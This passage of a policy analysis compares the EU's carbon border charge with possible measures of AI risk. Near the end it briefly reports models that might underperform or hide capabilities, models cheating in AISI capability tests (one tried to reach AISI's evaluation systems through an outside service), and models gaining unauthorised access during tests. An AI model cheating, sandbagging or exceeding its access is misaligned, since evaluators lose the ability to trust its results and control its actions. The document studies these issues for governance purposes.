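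A WTO panel applies WTO agreements, so it could not find the EU in breach of the Paris Agreement. Magnaghi argues that the principle of differentiated responsibilities should instead guide how panels read the chapeau. A panel could then decide that the same conditions do not prevail in Mozambique and Canada, and that treating their goods identically is arbitrary. US–Shrimp offers a little support for this approach. The panel that approved the revised turtle rules in 2001 urged the United States and Malaysia to reach an agreement that took differentiated responsibilities into account, but it did not make this a condition of its approval.

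### Russia's complaint

Russia opened the first WTO case against CBAM in May 2025. It claimed that the EU had set up "highly trade-restrictive and discriminatory mechanisms" under the pretext of climate policy, according to S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025). *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reports that the challenge includes the reporting duties, the method for calculating embedded emissions, the default values and the verification requirements.

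Russia also argues that the EU's free allowances are a subsidy that depends on exporting, which WTO rules prohibit. To decide which industries receive the allowances, the EU multiplies an industry's trade intensity by its emissions intensity, and treats the industry as at risk of leakage if the result exceeds 0.2. Garg explains that trade intensity includes exports, so an industry that exports more is more likely to qualify. Russia would have to show both that free allowances are a subsidy and that this formula makes them depend on exports in the prohibited sense.

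The EU refused to hold consultations, the first stage of a WTO dispute, and on 24 July 2026 it blocked Russia's first request for a panel. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Body set up the panel on 25 September. The EU could not block Russia's second request, because a second request succeeds automatically, as dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026) explains. The EU says it is confident that CBAM complies with WTO rules, and it will take part in the case but address only the panel, not Russia, according to EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026).

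The panel may never decide whether the EU must credit regulation. Panels often rule only on the claims they need to resolve a dispute, and this panel may be able to do that by ruling on other parts of the scheme. The EU may also have a security defence because of the war in Ukraine. In July, it said it had effectively suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia to protect its essential security interests. If it successfully relies on the GATT's separate exception for security measures in wartime, the panel could leave the questions about climate policy open.

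Russia is also poorly placed to argue for differentiated responsibilities, because the UN climate convention lists it among the industrialised countries. Other countries may make that argument. Thailand and 17 other WTO members reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to the Thai newspaper bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026). Third parties can submit arguments to the panel but cannot add their own claims.

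### Rulings without a working Appellate Body

If the EU loses, it may be able to keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing. A panel report binds the parties only once the Dispute Settlement Body adopts it, which cannot happen while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so an appeal can leave the case unresolved indefinitely.

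The EU criticises this situation but has used it. In November 2025 it announced an appeal against a panel report on its duties on Indonesian steel (Bahamas Trade Info, *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case*, 2025). The United States did the same in February 2026 after China challenged its tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act (Bahamas Trade Info, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*, 2026).

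The EU, China, Brazil and some other WTO members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Russia has not joined. A complaint about CBAM from China or Brazil could therefore end in a binding decision, while the EU could stall one from Russia.

Even if a panel report never became binding, it would show other governments how WTO judges view border carbon charges and strengthen the winning side in negotiations. A binding defeat would not necessarily end CBAM either. WTO rulings generally require a member to change its rules in future, but not to refund past charges. The EU could do as the United States did in 1999, and keep the law but change how it treats other countries' policies.

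## What other governments have asked for and how their policies have changed

Russia has challenged CBAM at the WTO, but most other governments that object to it have instead raised their concerns in trade talks and at climate conferences. Several have also introduced or widened carbon prices of their own. Energy Connects' *Europe to Bolster Carbon Border Levy Criticized by US and China* calls the charge "deeply unpopular" among major exporters to the EU, but they do not all want the same thing from the EU.

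### What governments have asked for

The United States has no national carbon price and has relied on standards and subsidies, so it would gain a lot if the EU credited regulation, but its concerns on record are narrower. In the EU-US joint statement on trade of August 2025, the EU noted US concerns about how CBAM treats small and medium-sized businesses. It promised to work on "additional flexibilities" beyond the 50-tonne exemption, but did not offer to credit American regulation.

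Clausing and colleagues pointed out in the 2024 Resources for the Future brief that American subsidies can still lower the charge by lowering measured emissions. They meant the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies, many of which Congress cut back in 2025. Congress has also considered its own border charges. One bill, the Foreign Pollution Fee Act, would charge importers but not American producers. A foreign mill that had paid a carbon price at home could then be charged again in the United States, unless the United States credited the first payment.

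India has repeatedly criticised CBAM as a unilateral measure, but the trade agreement it concluded with the EU in January 2026 did not exempt Indian goods. According to the Indian government, the EU instead promised to give India any flexibility it grants another country under CBAM, and to cooperate on recognising Indian carbon prices and verifiers. If the EU gave the United States special treatment, India could claim it too.

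China has called the charge "unfair" and "discriminatory" and warned of countermeasures. Wang (2026), in *When Climate Standards Become Trade Rules*, observes that China has mostly limited itself to official statements. One reason may be that only about 4% of its steel exports go to the EU. Severe overcapacity at home is also a bigger problem for the Chinese steel industry.

Some poorer countries have more to lose. South Africa's Presidential Climate Commission estimated that CBAM could affect 28,000 jobs and $2 billion of iron and steel exports, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2025). In 2021, iron and steel made up 31% of the value of Zambia's exports to the EU and 15% of Zimbabwe's.

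Developing countries raised the matter at COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. Some called for a multilateral dialogue, or even a permanent platform, to discuss unilateral trade measures. Countries at the conference agreed to hold talks on climate and trade in each of the next three years, but these talks cannot require the EU to change anything.

Developing countries object partly to the administrative burden, which credit for regulation would not remove. Wang warns that monitoring, reporting and verifying emissions could cost exporters more than the carbon charge. According to UN discussions, many developing countries still compile their national emissions reports ad hoc, without a permanent team of experts. Such a government would also struggle to document what its emission standards had cost each steelworks.

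### What the EU conceded

The EU has made the charge less burdensome but has not widened the kinds of policy it credits. The European Commission estimates that the 50-tonne exemption freed about 182,000 importers and saves them roughly €1.1 billion a year in administrative costs. Default carbon prices and the list of recognised systems make it simpler to claim a deduction. The emergency exemption in the December 2026 deal applies only when circumstances would harm the EU's own market, according to Reuters, so it helps exporters less than it may seem to.

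The European Commission seemed to offer a larger concession in its December 2025 proposal. The Commission's *Commission strengthens the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026) announced that "trusted international partners" would benefit from simplifications, and that the proposal introduced "the concept of equivalence in carbon tax and price deduction". A government that relies on regulation might have hoped that the EU would now accept its rules as equivalent to a carbon price.

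The legal text tells the European Commission to follow "the principle of equivalence" when it converts a foreign carbon price into a number of certificates. The proposal adds only one definition to the CBAM law, for "abusive practices", and does not define equivalence. Wherever "equivalence" appears in the rules on deductions, it refers to comparing one carbon price with another.

The proposal would also let the EU make agreements with other countries on carbon pricing, which the founding law already allowed, and on accreditation bodies (the organisations that license verifiers), which is new. If the EU recognised South Korea's accreditation body, for instance, a verifier licensed in Seoul could check a Korean mill without a second licence from Europe. Recognising these bodies could ease the shortage of verifiers, which would help a regulated mill prove that its emissions are low.

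*Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* (Fischer and Mehling, 2026) describes two further concessions in the May 2026 draft of the deduction rules. First, if a government paid carbon revenue back to a particular plant as a subsidy for cutting emissions, the EU would not treat the subsidy as compensation. If a government taxed a steelworks €20 million and gave it €15 million towards a cleaner furnace, the importer could still deduct the full €20 million. Second, the draft settles a doubt about unclaimed rebates, which would not reduce the deduction if the producer could prove that it had not requested them.

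The first of these comes close to crediting something other than a price. The government in the example keeps only €5 million and spends the rest on cleaner production, yet its exporters get credit for the whole tax. If the government instead ordered the steelworks to install the furnace, its exporters would get no deduction.

The EU institutions disagreed most openly about international carbon credits. In its December proposal, the Commission suggested it might recognise credits under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement. The Council's Cypriot presidency supported the idea more firmly in a March draft. Mohammed Chahim, the Parliament's lead negotiator, called the discussion "premature and counterproductive", and by the end of May the presidency had dropped the passage. The Commission kept a limited role for the credits in its own draft, and Fischer and Mehling say it could do so whatever Parliament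 and the Council preferred.

Timing is one reason for caution. A country that sells an Article 6 credit promises to add the emissions back to its own account, so that two countries do not count the same cut. But many climate targets run to 2030 or 2035, and nobody can check whether the seller kept its promise until after that. An importer would have claimed the deduction years earlier.

Credits within a domestic system are harder to ignore. Twenty-six of the 41 emissions trading systems in operation let firms use domestic offsets, and Colombia lets firms cover up to half of their carbon tax with credits. A firm that owed a tax of €5 per tonne and covered half of its emissions with €3 credits would pay an average of €4 per tonne. The draft would count that amount because it is what the firm paid.

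### Why a deduction for prices encourages prices

A government whose exporters face CBAM can collect the money itself by taxing their emissions. Mozambique, for example, sold over 95% of its aluminium exports to the EU in 2019. If it taxed its smelter's emissions at the EU price, the company would pay about as much as before, but the revenue would go to Mozambique's government instead of the EU. Clausing and colleagues see this as a powerful incentive to price carbon. They add that a government can blame the EU for the tax, telling companies that they would have to pay anyway.

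The incentive to introduce a carbon price depends heavily on how much of its output a country sells to the EU. Suppose a country's steel mills emit 20 million tonnes of CO2 a year and a new carbon tax of €10 per tonne raises €200 million. If 95% of the steel goes to the EU, €190 million of this would otherwise have gone to the EU in border charges (once European free allocation has ended). If only 4% goes there, the figure is €8 million, and the other €192 million is a new cost for the mills. Fischer and Mehling cite research that puts exports to the EU at 1% to 6% of output in most cases. For most countries, keeping the revenue at home is too small a gain to justify a carbon price on a whole industry.

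The incentive would grow if other large markets introduced border charges. Britain's starts in 2027 and will also credit foreign carbon prices. Australia and Canada are considering similar schemes.

### How far carbon pricing has spread

Carbon pricing has spread quickly. The number of carbon taxes and trading systems outside the EU rose from 32 in 2019, when the EU first announced CBAM, to 57 in August 2025. Fischer and Mehling take these figures from the World Bank and count Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland with the EU, because their systems are linked to the EU ETS.

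Clausing and colleagues made an early attempt to connect the growth with CBAM. They counted 44 advances in 37 countries between January 2019 and July 2024, including carbon prices and border charges that governments had introduced, were preparing or had said they would consider. They also counted policies that were only under discussion and that no official source had confirmed, so the total is a better measure of governments' interest than of the prices firms pay.

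They then searched news coverage in places that had no carbon price in July 2019, excluding the United States. Mentions of carbon pricing and border charges rose about fourfold, peaking whenever CBAM passed a milestone, while the total number of news items did not rise in the same way. In the United States, which is less exposed to CBAM, coverage also peaked at the milestones but then fell back. This pattern is consistent with CBAM drawing attention to carbon pricing. But the searches included terms for border charges, so some of the increase must come from articles about CBAM itself, and more coverage does not necessarily lead to a carbon tax.

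A better test is whether the countries most exposed to CBAM acted more often than the rest, since exposure should make little difference if carbon pricing were spreading for unrelated reasons. Fischer and Mehling report that Bahí, Fuchs and Reverdy, in a 2026 working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, found that countries with greater trade exposure were significantly more likely to announce or adopt carbon pricing. Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz, also writing in 2026, estimated that this effect on other countries' policies leads to significantly larger emission cuts than business as usual. Their estimate depends on a modelled world without the effect, so it shows what CBAM could achieve, not how much it has already cut emissions.

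### Other explanations for the rise

Countries that are more exposed to CBAM also tend to have other reasons to adopt a carbon price. Many of the countries that sell heavy industrial goods to the EU are its neighbours, and some, such as Türkiye and Ukraine, are candidates to join it. A new member state would have to adopt the EU ETS even if CBAM did not exist.

Some plans are also older than CBAM. China announced its national carbon market in 2017 and intended from the start to extend it beyond power stations to industries such as steel and cement. CBAM may have affected the timing, since Clausing and colleagues noted in 2024 that China was considering adding steel, cement and aluminium before the charges began in 2026. But counting the whole policy as a result of CBAM would overstate its effect. Other governments may have acted because they needed revenue, because the Paris Agreement requires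 a new climate target every five years, or because the World Bank was helping them prepare a trading system.

Several major emitters have named CBAM as a principal reason for their policies. This is useful evidence, but a minister introducing an unpopular tax has a strong incentive to blame the EU for it, as the scapegoat argument predicts.

CBAM probably sped up carbon pricing in the countries that trade most with Europe. It is much less clear how many of the 25 additional instruments exist because of it.

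The studies compare a world with CBAM to one without it, so they also don't show whether the EU is right to refuse credit for regulation. That would require a comparison with a version of CBAM that credited both prices and standards. Under that version, fewer governments would presumably have chosen a carbon price, but some might have adopted stricter standards, and nobody has shown which version would have cut emissions more.

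### How much the new systems could cover

CBAM applies to imported goods that account for only 0.15% to 0.6% of global emissions, so its influence on other governments could easily matter more than the charge itself. Türkiye, Vietnam, Indonesia, India and Brazil are setting up carbon pricing systems, and China is extending its own to industry. Together these could cover another 12.5% of global emissions, according to a 2025 article by Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz.

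But the price per tonne matters as well as the number of tonnes covered. Suppose all plants in the new systems received 90% of their allowances free and bought the rest at €10, so that they paid an average of €1 per tonne. They would pay €125 for every 1,000 tonnes of global emissions. CBAM covers at most 6 of those 1,000 tonnes, but importers paying €75 per tonne on them would pay €450.

The new systems look better when compared on how much a plant gains by cutting emissions, because free allowances need not weaken that incentive. Each plant would save €10 for every tonne it cut, and this would apply to 125 tonnes in every 1,000. Many cheap cuts might become worthwhile, but a new furnace would not. The 12.5% also assumes that all these governments carry out their plans.

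### Systems that charge little, or charge only exports

One way a government might try to satisfy the EU at the lowest cost to its own industry is to set up an emissions trading system and give away nearly all the allowances. Fischer and Mehling say that average carbon prices in the emerging systems are well below the EU's, and in some cases close to zero. The EU doesn't reward this directly, because it deducts from its border charge only what producers pay net of free allowances and rebates. But the World Bank still counts such a system as a carbon pricing instrument, so the number of instruments can double without much change in what producers pay.

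A carbon pricing system that charges firms almost nothing at first may become stricter later. The EU ETS began with generous free allocation, and a country that has built a registry and measured its factories' emissions can tighten the rules when there is political support. It is uncertain whether today's new systems will do the same, especially where most of the output is sold at home and so isn't subject to CBAM.

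The other strategy is to charge a carbon price only on exports. WTO law doesn't generally forbid export taxes, although the US Constitution does. In 2024, Clausing and colleagues still considered it unclear whether the EU would credit such a tax, but the eligibility tests in the final rules exclude it.

Fischer and Mehling explain why a carbon price on exports alone would do little to prevent leakage. When a company decides where to build a mill, it looks at the carbon cost of everything the mill will make. If a foreign mill pays €75 per tonne of CO2 on 5% of its output and nothing on the rest, it pays an average of €3.75 per tonne. It can still undercut European mills when selling to Egypt or Brazil, where CBAM doesn't apply, and use the profits to expand.

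Some members of the European Parliament nevertheless proposed a compromise in May. Under the proposal, a country with a domestic carbon price could have added an export tax to cover the gap between its price and the EU's, and importers could have deducted both from the border charge.

Carbon pricing is also a poor fit for some governments. A trading system needs a registry, reliable measurements and enough firms to make a market. A country with one aluminium smelter could tax it but could hardly run a carbon market. Clausing and colleagues worry about a local version of this problem. If the EU credited local carbon prices, a district with a single exporting factory could introduce a carbon price just for that factory.

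### Ways for exporters to close the gap at home

Fischer and Mehling accept the EU's insistence on a domestic carbon price but want exporting countries to keep more of the money. They argue that CBAM was never meant to raise revenue, and that payments from poorer countries to the EU budget fit badly with rich countries' promise to mobilise $300 billion a year in climate finance by 2035. They therefore propose three ways for a country with a low effective carbon price to bring the price on its exports up to the EU's.

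In the first, a government sets a high carbon price and gives most allowances away, but makes producers pay for those used on exports to Europe. Take a mill that emits 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, in a country where allowances cost €75 and 90% are free. The mill pays €15 per tonne of steel, so its importer would owe the EU the remaining €135 (again ignoring the EU's own free allocation). If the government charged the mill for all the allowances used on steel exported to Europe, the mill would pay €150 at home and the importer would owe nothing. The total is the same, but the €135 goes to the exporting country instead of the EU.

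The second option lets exporters buy carbon credits beyond what their domestic scheme requires and count the price towards the CBAM bill. The third lets them pay more carbon tax than they owe or buy more allowances than they need. The extra demand for allowances could raise the price for everyone in the system and so cut emissions further. The EU would have to ensure that exporters permanently gave up the extra allowances, since they could otherwise resell them once the importer had claimed the deduction.

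The table gives Fischer and Mehling's own ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements.

| Option | Encourages carbon pricing | Revenue kept at home | Protects against leakage | Administrative burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge exporters for free allowances | Strongly | High | Moderate to strong | Moderate |
| Buy extra carbon credits | Weakly to moderately | Partial | Moderate | High, if the EU checks their quality |
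| Overpay tax or buy extra allowances | Moderately to strongly | High | Moderate to strong | Low to moderate |

All three options resemble the export-only price that Fischer and Mehling reject, because the mill pays the full amount only on what it sells to Europe. The important difference with the first is that every producer in the country gains €75 by cutting a tonne of emissions, whether it exports or not. The second and third require only some domestic price, which could be very low. But CBAM itself charges only the steel that enters the EU, so all three options would protect European mills in their home market at least as well as the charge does now.

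They prefer governments to make the payments compulsory, because payments under a binding scheme fit the definition of a carbon price more easily. A voluntary payment would need a special rule. The May draft also required schemes to treat all operators in a sector "without discrimination", so a strict reader could object to higher payments for exporters. The draft seemed most compatible with the first option, because it assessed the effective price plant by plant. Governments would have to check the terms of the November regulation before designing a scheme around it.

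These proposals would do little for a government that relies on standards, because they add ways to pay a carbon price without allowing a substitute for one. Its producers have no carbon payment to top up, so the government would first have to introduce a carbon price across the whole industry, on top of the rules producers already follow.

### An exception for the poorest countries

Fischer and Mehling would relax the requirement only for the least developed countries. These 44 countries have about 1.1 billion people and produced only about 1.1% of the world's CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2019. In one version of the proposal, their exporters could buy Article 6 credits instead of paying a domestic carbon price, perhaps only from projects in their own country. The EU made a similar exception for least developed countries when it stopped accepting other new international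 credits in the EU ETS.

A second version would lower the price itself. With certificates at €80, the EU might treat an exporter from one of these countries as having met its whole obligation by paying €20 per tonne of CO2. On steel with 2 tonnes of embedded emissions, the exporter would pay €40 instead of €160. The required price would rise over time. The idea builds on a proposal by economists at the IMF for minimum carbon prices of $75 in advanced economies, $50 in middle-income ones and $25 in low-income ones.

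Here the EU would accept an unequal price as equivalent, for fairness. It would only have to look up the country's income and apply a rate that governments had agreed, without calculating what any foreign policy had cost or achieved. Chahim has acknowledged that the EU and the least developed countries could share an interest in recognising other forms of carbon pricing, but he wanted a thorough assessment of the risks first.

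## What could serve as a price or a unit of harm in AI safety

The CBAM charge is the tonnes emitted in making the goods multiplied by a price per tonne. A foreign carbon price lowers the charge through a deduction, and a foreign emission standard lowers it by reducing the tonnes emitted.

The EU can therefore refuse to credit regulation without ignoring what regulation achieves. A state that regulates AI could do the same only if it had an accepted measure of risk. Suppose a foreign government orders a developer to add safeguards that halve the chance of a criminal using its model to build a weapon. With such a measure, the state would record a lower risk and could treat the model better without studying the foreign law. Without one, the foreign rule would change nothing the state records, so refusing to credit the rule would mean ignoring it completely.

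The missing unit is therefore a bigger problem than the missing price. A state that had a unit of harm could set one limit for all models, foreign and domestic, even without a price. A price alone would let it deduct one payment from another, but it still wouldn't know whether the models were safe.

The carbon rules suggest four tests for a substitute. It should be tied to risk, as a tonne of CO2 is tied to warming. Outsiders should be able to observe it, and it should be hard for companies to manipulate. If it is a payment, it should be counted after subtracting subsidies, just as the EU subtracts rebates and free allowances. Researchers have proposed most of the candidates for other purposes, such as deciding which developers to regulate, so any judgement of how well they would work for crediting foreign rules is largely inference.

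### Compliance costs and safety budgets

The simplest candidate for a price is what a developer spends to comply with its own country's rules. Suppose two developers must test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. One automates the tests for €5 million, and the other pays consultants €20 million. If the importing state deducted the cost from its border charge, the second developer would get four times as much credit for the same tests.

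Someone would also have to estimate what the developer would have done without the rule, as with a steelworks' new furnace. For example, a developer needs strong security to stop competitors from stealing its model, whether or not a law requires it. The largest cost may be delay. If a safety review delays a product by two months, the loss depends on what customers would have bought in a market that changes every few weeks.

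Safety spending as a share of the research budget looks easier to compare. The nearest proposal is in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argues for regulating large developers as companies rather than regulating particular models. It suggests annual spending on research and development as one possible trigger for regulation. Such a trigger gives a company a reason to report less spending, which auditors can check against its accounts. Crediting safety spending would give the company a reason to report more, and "safety" is much less clearly defined than research as a whole.

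For example, a developer that spends 5% of a €10 billion research budget on safety, or €500 million, could double its reported share by relabelling €500 million of ordinary reliability testing as safety work. A smaller developer that spends 10% of a €1 billion budget has a higher share but spends a fifth as much, and neither the share nor the amount measures how dangerous a developer's models are. Subsidies distort the comparison further. If a government institute tests models free of charge, developers in that country can spend less and be just as safe.

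### Insurance premiums

A liability insurance premium is a better candidate, because an insurer that expects larger losses charges more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains how compulsory insurance can correct the "judgment-proof problem", which arises because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Through premiums, the company pays for expected losses in advance and over time. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has little reason to insure against claims it could never pay.

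Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing €100 billion of damage, an expected loss of €100 million a year. A developer with assets of €20 billion would treat this as an expected loss of €20 million a year, because it cannot lose more than it owns. The premium for an insurance policy that pays out at most €1 billion would reflect only €1 million of expected loss a year, 1% of the total, plus the insurer's costs and profit.

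A state could require a higher limit, but only if insurers were willing to sell it. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build up the American market for AI insurance. The American developer Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

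Premiums also depend on each country's law. The same model would cost more to insure where courts award higher damages, and less where the government promises to cover the largest losses. That promise is a subsidy, which the importing state would have to estimate and subtract.

A deduction for premiums would also reward riskier models unless the importing state had its own charge that rose with risk. Under CBAM, a dirtier mill gets a larger deduction, but its border charge rises by more. Without such a charge, a developer with a dangerous model and a high premium would earn more credit than a developer with a safe one.

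### Tradable compute permits

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) makes the closest proposal to a carbon price for AI. The price would be on compute, the computing power developers use to train models. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for the compute they used and could trade the permits with one another.

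The regulator would weight the permits by risk. Independent evaluators would assess a developer's safeguards and the potential for misuse, and the regulator would use their findings to set a multiplier that raised or lowered the number of permits required. Suppose a permit costs €1 million and covers 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 100 permits before weighting. With a multiplier of 0.8 the developer pays €80 million, and with a multiplier of 1.5 it pays €150 million. Better safeguards could therefore save the developer up to €70 million.

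CBAM's deduction could be used here almost unchanged. If the developer had paid €150 million at home and the importing state's multiplier was 2.0, the importing state would charge €200 million, deduct €150 million and collect €50 million. It would also have to subtract any free permits. But the two states would still have to agree on how to evaluate models, or at least accept that their multipliers would differ. Only the multiplier depends on safeguards, so the permit system can't put a price on risk until there is a way to measure it.

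Pricing compute may also lead developers to build equally dangerous models with less compute. That would reduce the compute used without reducing the danger, whereas a steelworks that responds to a carbon price by emitting less does exactly what the price is for. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American export controls on advanced chips had a similar effect, pushing the Chinese developer DeepSeek to match leading models with a fraction of the usual compute.

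Bornstein and Bedi welcome such efficiency. They propose their own trading system, covering the compute used to run models, to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. A state that credited payments under their system would be crediting energy policy.

They also mention a scheme more directly tied to safety. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems. Outsiders could easily see the deposit, and another state could count it towards a deposit that it required itself. With a deposit of €100 million and a 2% chance of forfeiting it, the expected cost would be €2 million. However, developers would have a strong reason not to find or report problems before the period ended, and even a very large deposit would be small compared with the damage from a catastrophe.

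### Training compute as a unit

The number of operations used to train a model, known as training compute, is the candidate most like a tonne of emissions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists its advantages. It is easy to measure, even before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. It also correlates with a model's capabilities and therefore with its risks. The EU already uses it in the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

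But compute does not measure the effect of a safety rule. If a government requires a developer to block dangerous requests and protect its model from theft, the model may become much safer, but the number of operations used to train it stays the same. A state that used compute as its unit of harm therefore could not recognise foreign regulation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as useful because it is easy to measure, but calls it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

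Compute is also becoming a worse proxy. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 10²⁴ in two years at the lower rate, and less than 10²² at the higher rate. By contrast, a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2028 will warm the planet about as much as one emitted in 2026, so the EU doesn't have to keep redefining its unit.

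Developers can also obtain a powerful model without using much training compute of their own. They can fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). They can distil an existing model by training a smaller one on its outputs, or let a model compute for longer when it answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none covers the compute used to run a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many leading models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill of that year.

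Even the rules for counting training compute are open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, the computing used to generate training data, and any learning that continues after release. Each question has several reasonable answers, so two states might count the same model differently, and developers would look for the answers that kept them below the threshold. LawAI, a legal research institute, uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that fail because a proxy in the law no longer tracks the law's purpose.

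### Measuring capabilities, safeguards and incidents

Dangerous-capability scores measure what a model can do, such as how many of a set of hacking tasks it completes. They are a more direct measure of risk than compute, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a capability is only a source of risk. The harm also depends on who uses the model and against whom. Testers also often switch safeguards off to see what a model can do, so a law requiring better safeguards might not change the score.

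A developer seeking credit would want a low score and could get one by not trying hard to bring out the model's abilities. The model might also underperform. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Scores can also be too high if models cheat. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has found models cheating in capability tests and treats its count of detected attempts as a lower bound. In one test, which was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

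Safeguard tests would measure the effect of regulation more directly. Experts try to make a model break its safety rules and record how long it takes. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's rules, rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. A law that made developers strengthen their safeguards could plausibly produce such an increase.

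Hours of expert time are observable and fairly hard to fake if an outside team does the testing. But a 40-fold increase in time doesn't mean that misuse is 40 times less likely. The experts could still bypass every system they tested, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes. The number also depends on the testers' skill and tools, so British and Korean figures would be comparable only if both countries used similar teams. These tests cover misuse by people, not harmful actions that a model takes without being asked.

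Incident rates are attractive because they count what has actually gone wrong, but they depend on where people look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000, but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four, or one in 120 million.

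The rate fell about 2,500-fold, although the models had not changed, because the wider search included many tests where such an incident was unlikely. A state that gave credit for low rates would have to prescribe which transcripts to count. It would also penalise developers that searched carefully, since a company that doesn't look will report no incidents.

Incident rates are even less informative about rare disasters. If a type of catastrophe hasn't happened in ten years, its annual probability could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Governments cannot wait for enough catastrophes to estimate the rate properly.

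### Expected damage in money

Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI have tried to build the missing unit by combining such evidence into an estimate of harm. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. They estimate these factors first without AI and then with a model of a given capability, and the difference in harm is the model's contribution.

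For example, 100 criminal groups might each make ten attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and €1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is €20 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15 and the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage rises to €45 million, so the model adds €25 million. A law that made the model refuse most criminal requests would reduce that €25 million, much as a steel standard reduces the tonnes of carbon emitted.

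This is the most promising unit in principle, but its inputs are mostly judgements. Because few people are expert in both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to make estimates in the role of five different security experts. The trend in its estimates closely matched that of one of two groups of human experts. If a border charge depended on such estimates, exporting and importing governments would each bring their own experts, as they would in a dispute over a steelworks' baseline.

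The method also leaves out much of what governments worry about most. Murray and colleagues have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They say it probably underestimates the total where rare events cause most of the damage, and that they had to give up on a single figure for "total risk" because credible estimates required narrow, detailed scenarios. A more basic problem, according to *Dark Speculation* (2025), is that nobody can list all the relevant events in advance, since many possible harms have never occurred or been imagined.

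The table gives rough judgements of each candidate on the four tests. Subsidies do not affect the units, because the units measure a model or its effects rather than what anyone paid.

| Candidate | Tied to risk | Observable by outsiders | Hard to manipulate | Net of subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | Weakly | Through company records | No | After adjustment |
| Safety share of research budget | Weakly | Through company records | No | After adjustment |
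| Insurance premium | Up to the policy limit | Yes | Fairly | Not if the state covers large losses |
| Risk-weighted compute permits | Through the multiplier | Payment yes, multiplier partly | Partly | After subtracting free permits |
| Training compute | Weakly, and less each year | Mostly | Partly | Unaffected |
| Dangerous-capability scores | Partly | With access to the model | No | Unaffected |
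| Safeguard tests | For misuse only | With access to the model | Fairly | Unaffected |
| Incident rates | For common failures only | Rarely | No | Unaffected |
| Expected damage | Yes, where experts can estimate it | Method yes, inputs partly | Partly | Unaffected |

"With access to the model" is a demanding condition. A verifier at a steelworks can inspect the fuel records and the furnace. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers part of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers had only the report itself to work from. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

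The results also come in different forms. Anthropic states many of its conclusions in words, such as "low" or "very unlikely". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act lets developers express risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or in numbers. Two developers could both follow the code and still produce estimates that can't be subtracted from one another.

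### Models that recognise a test

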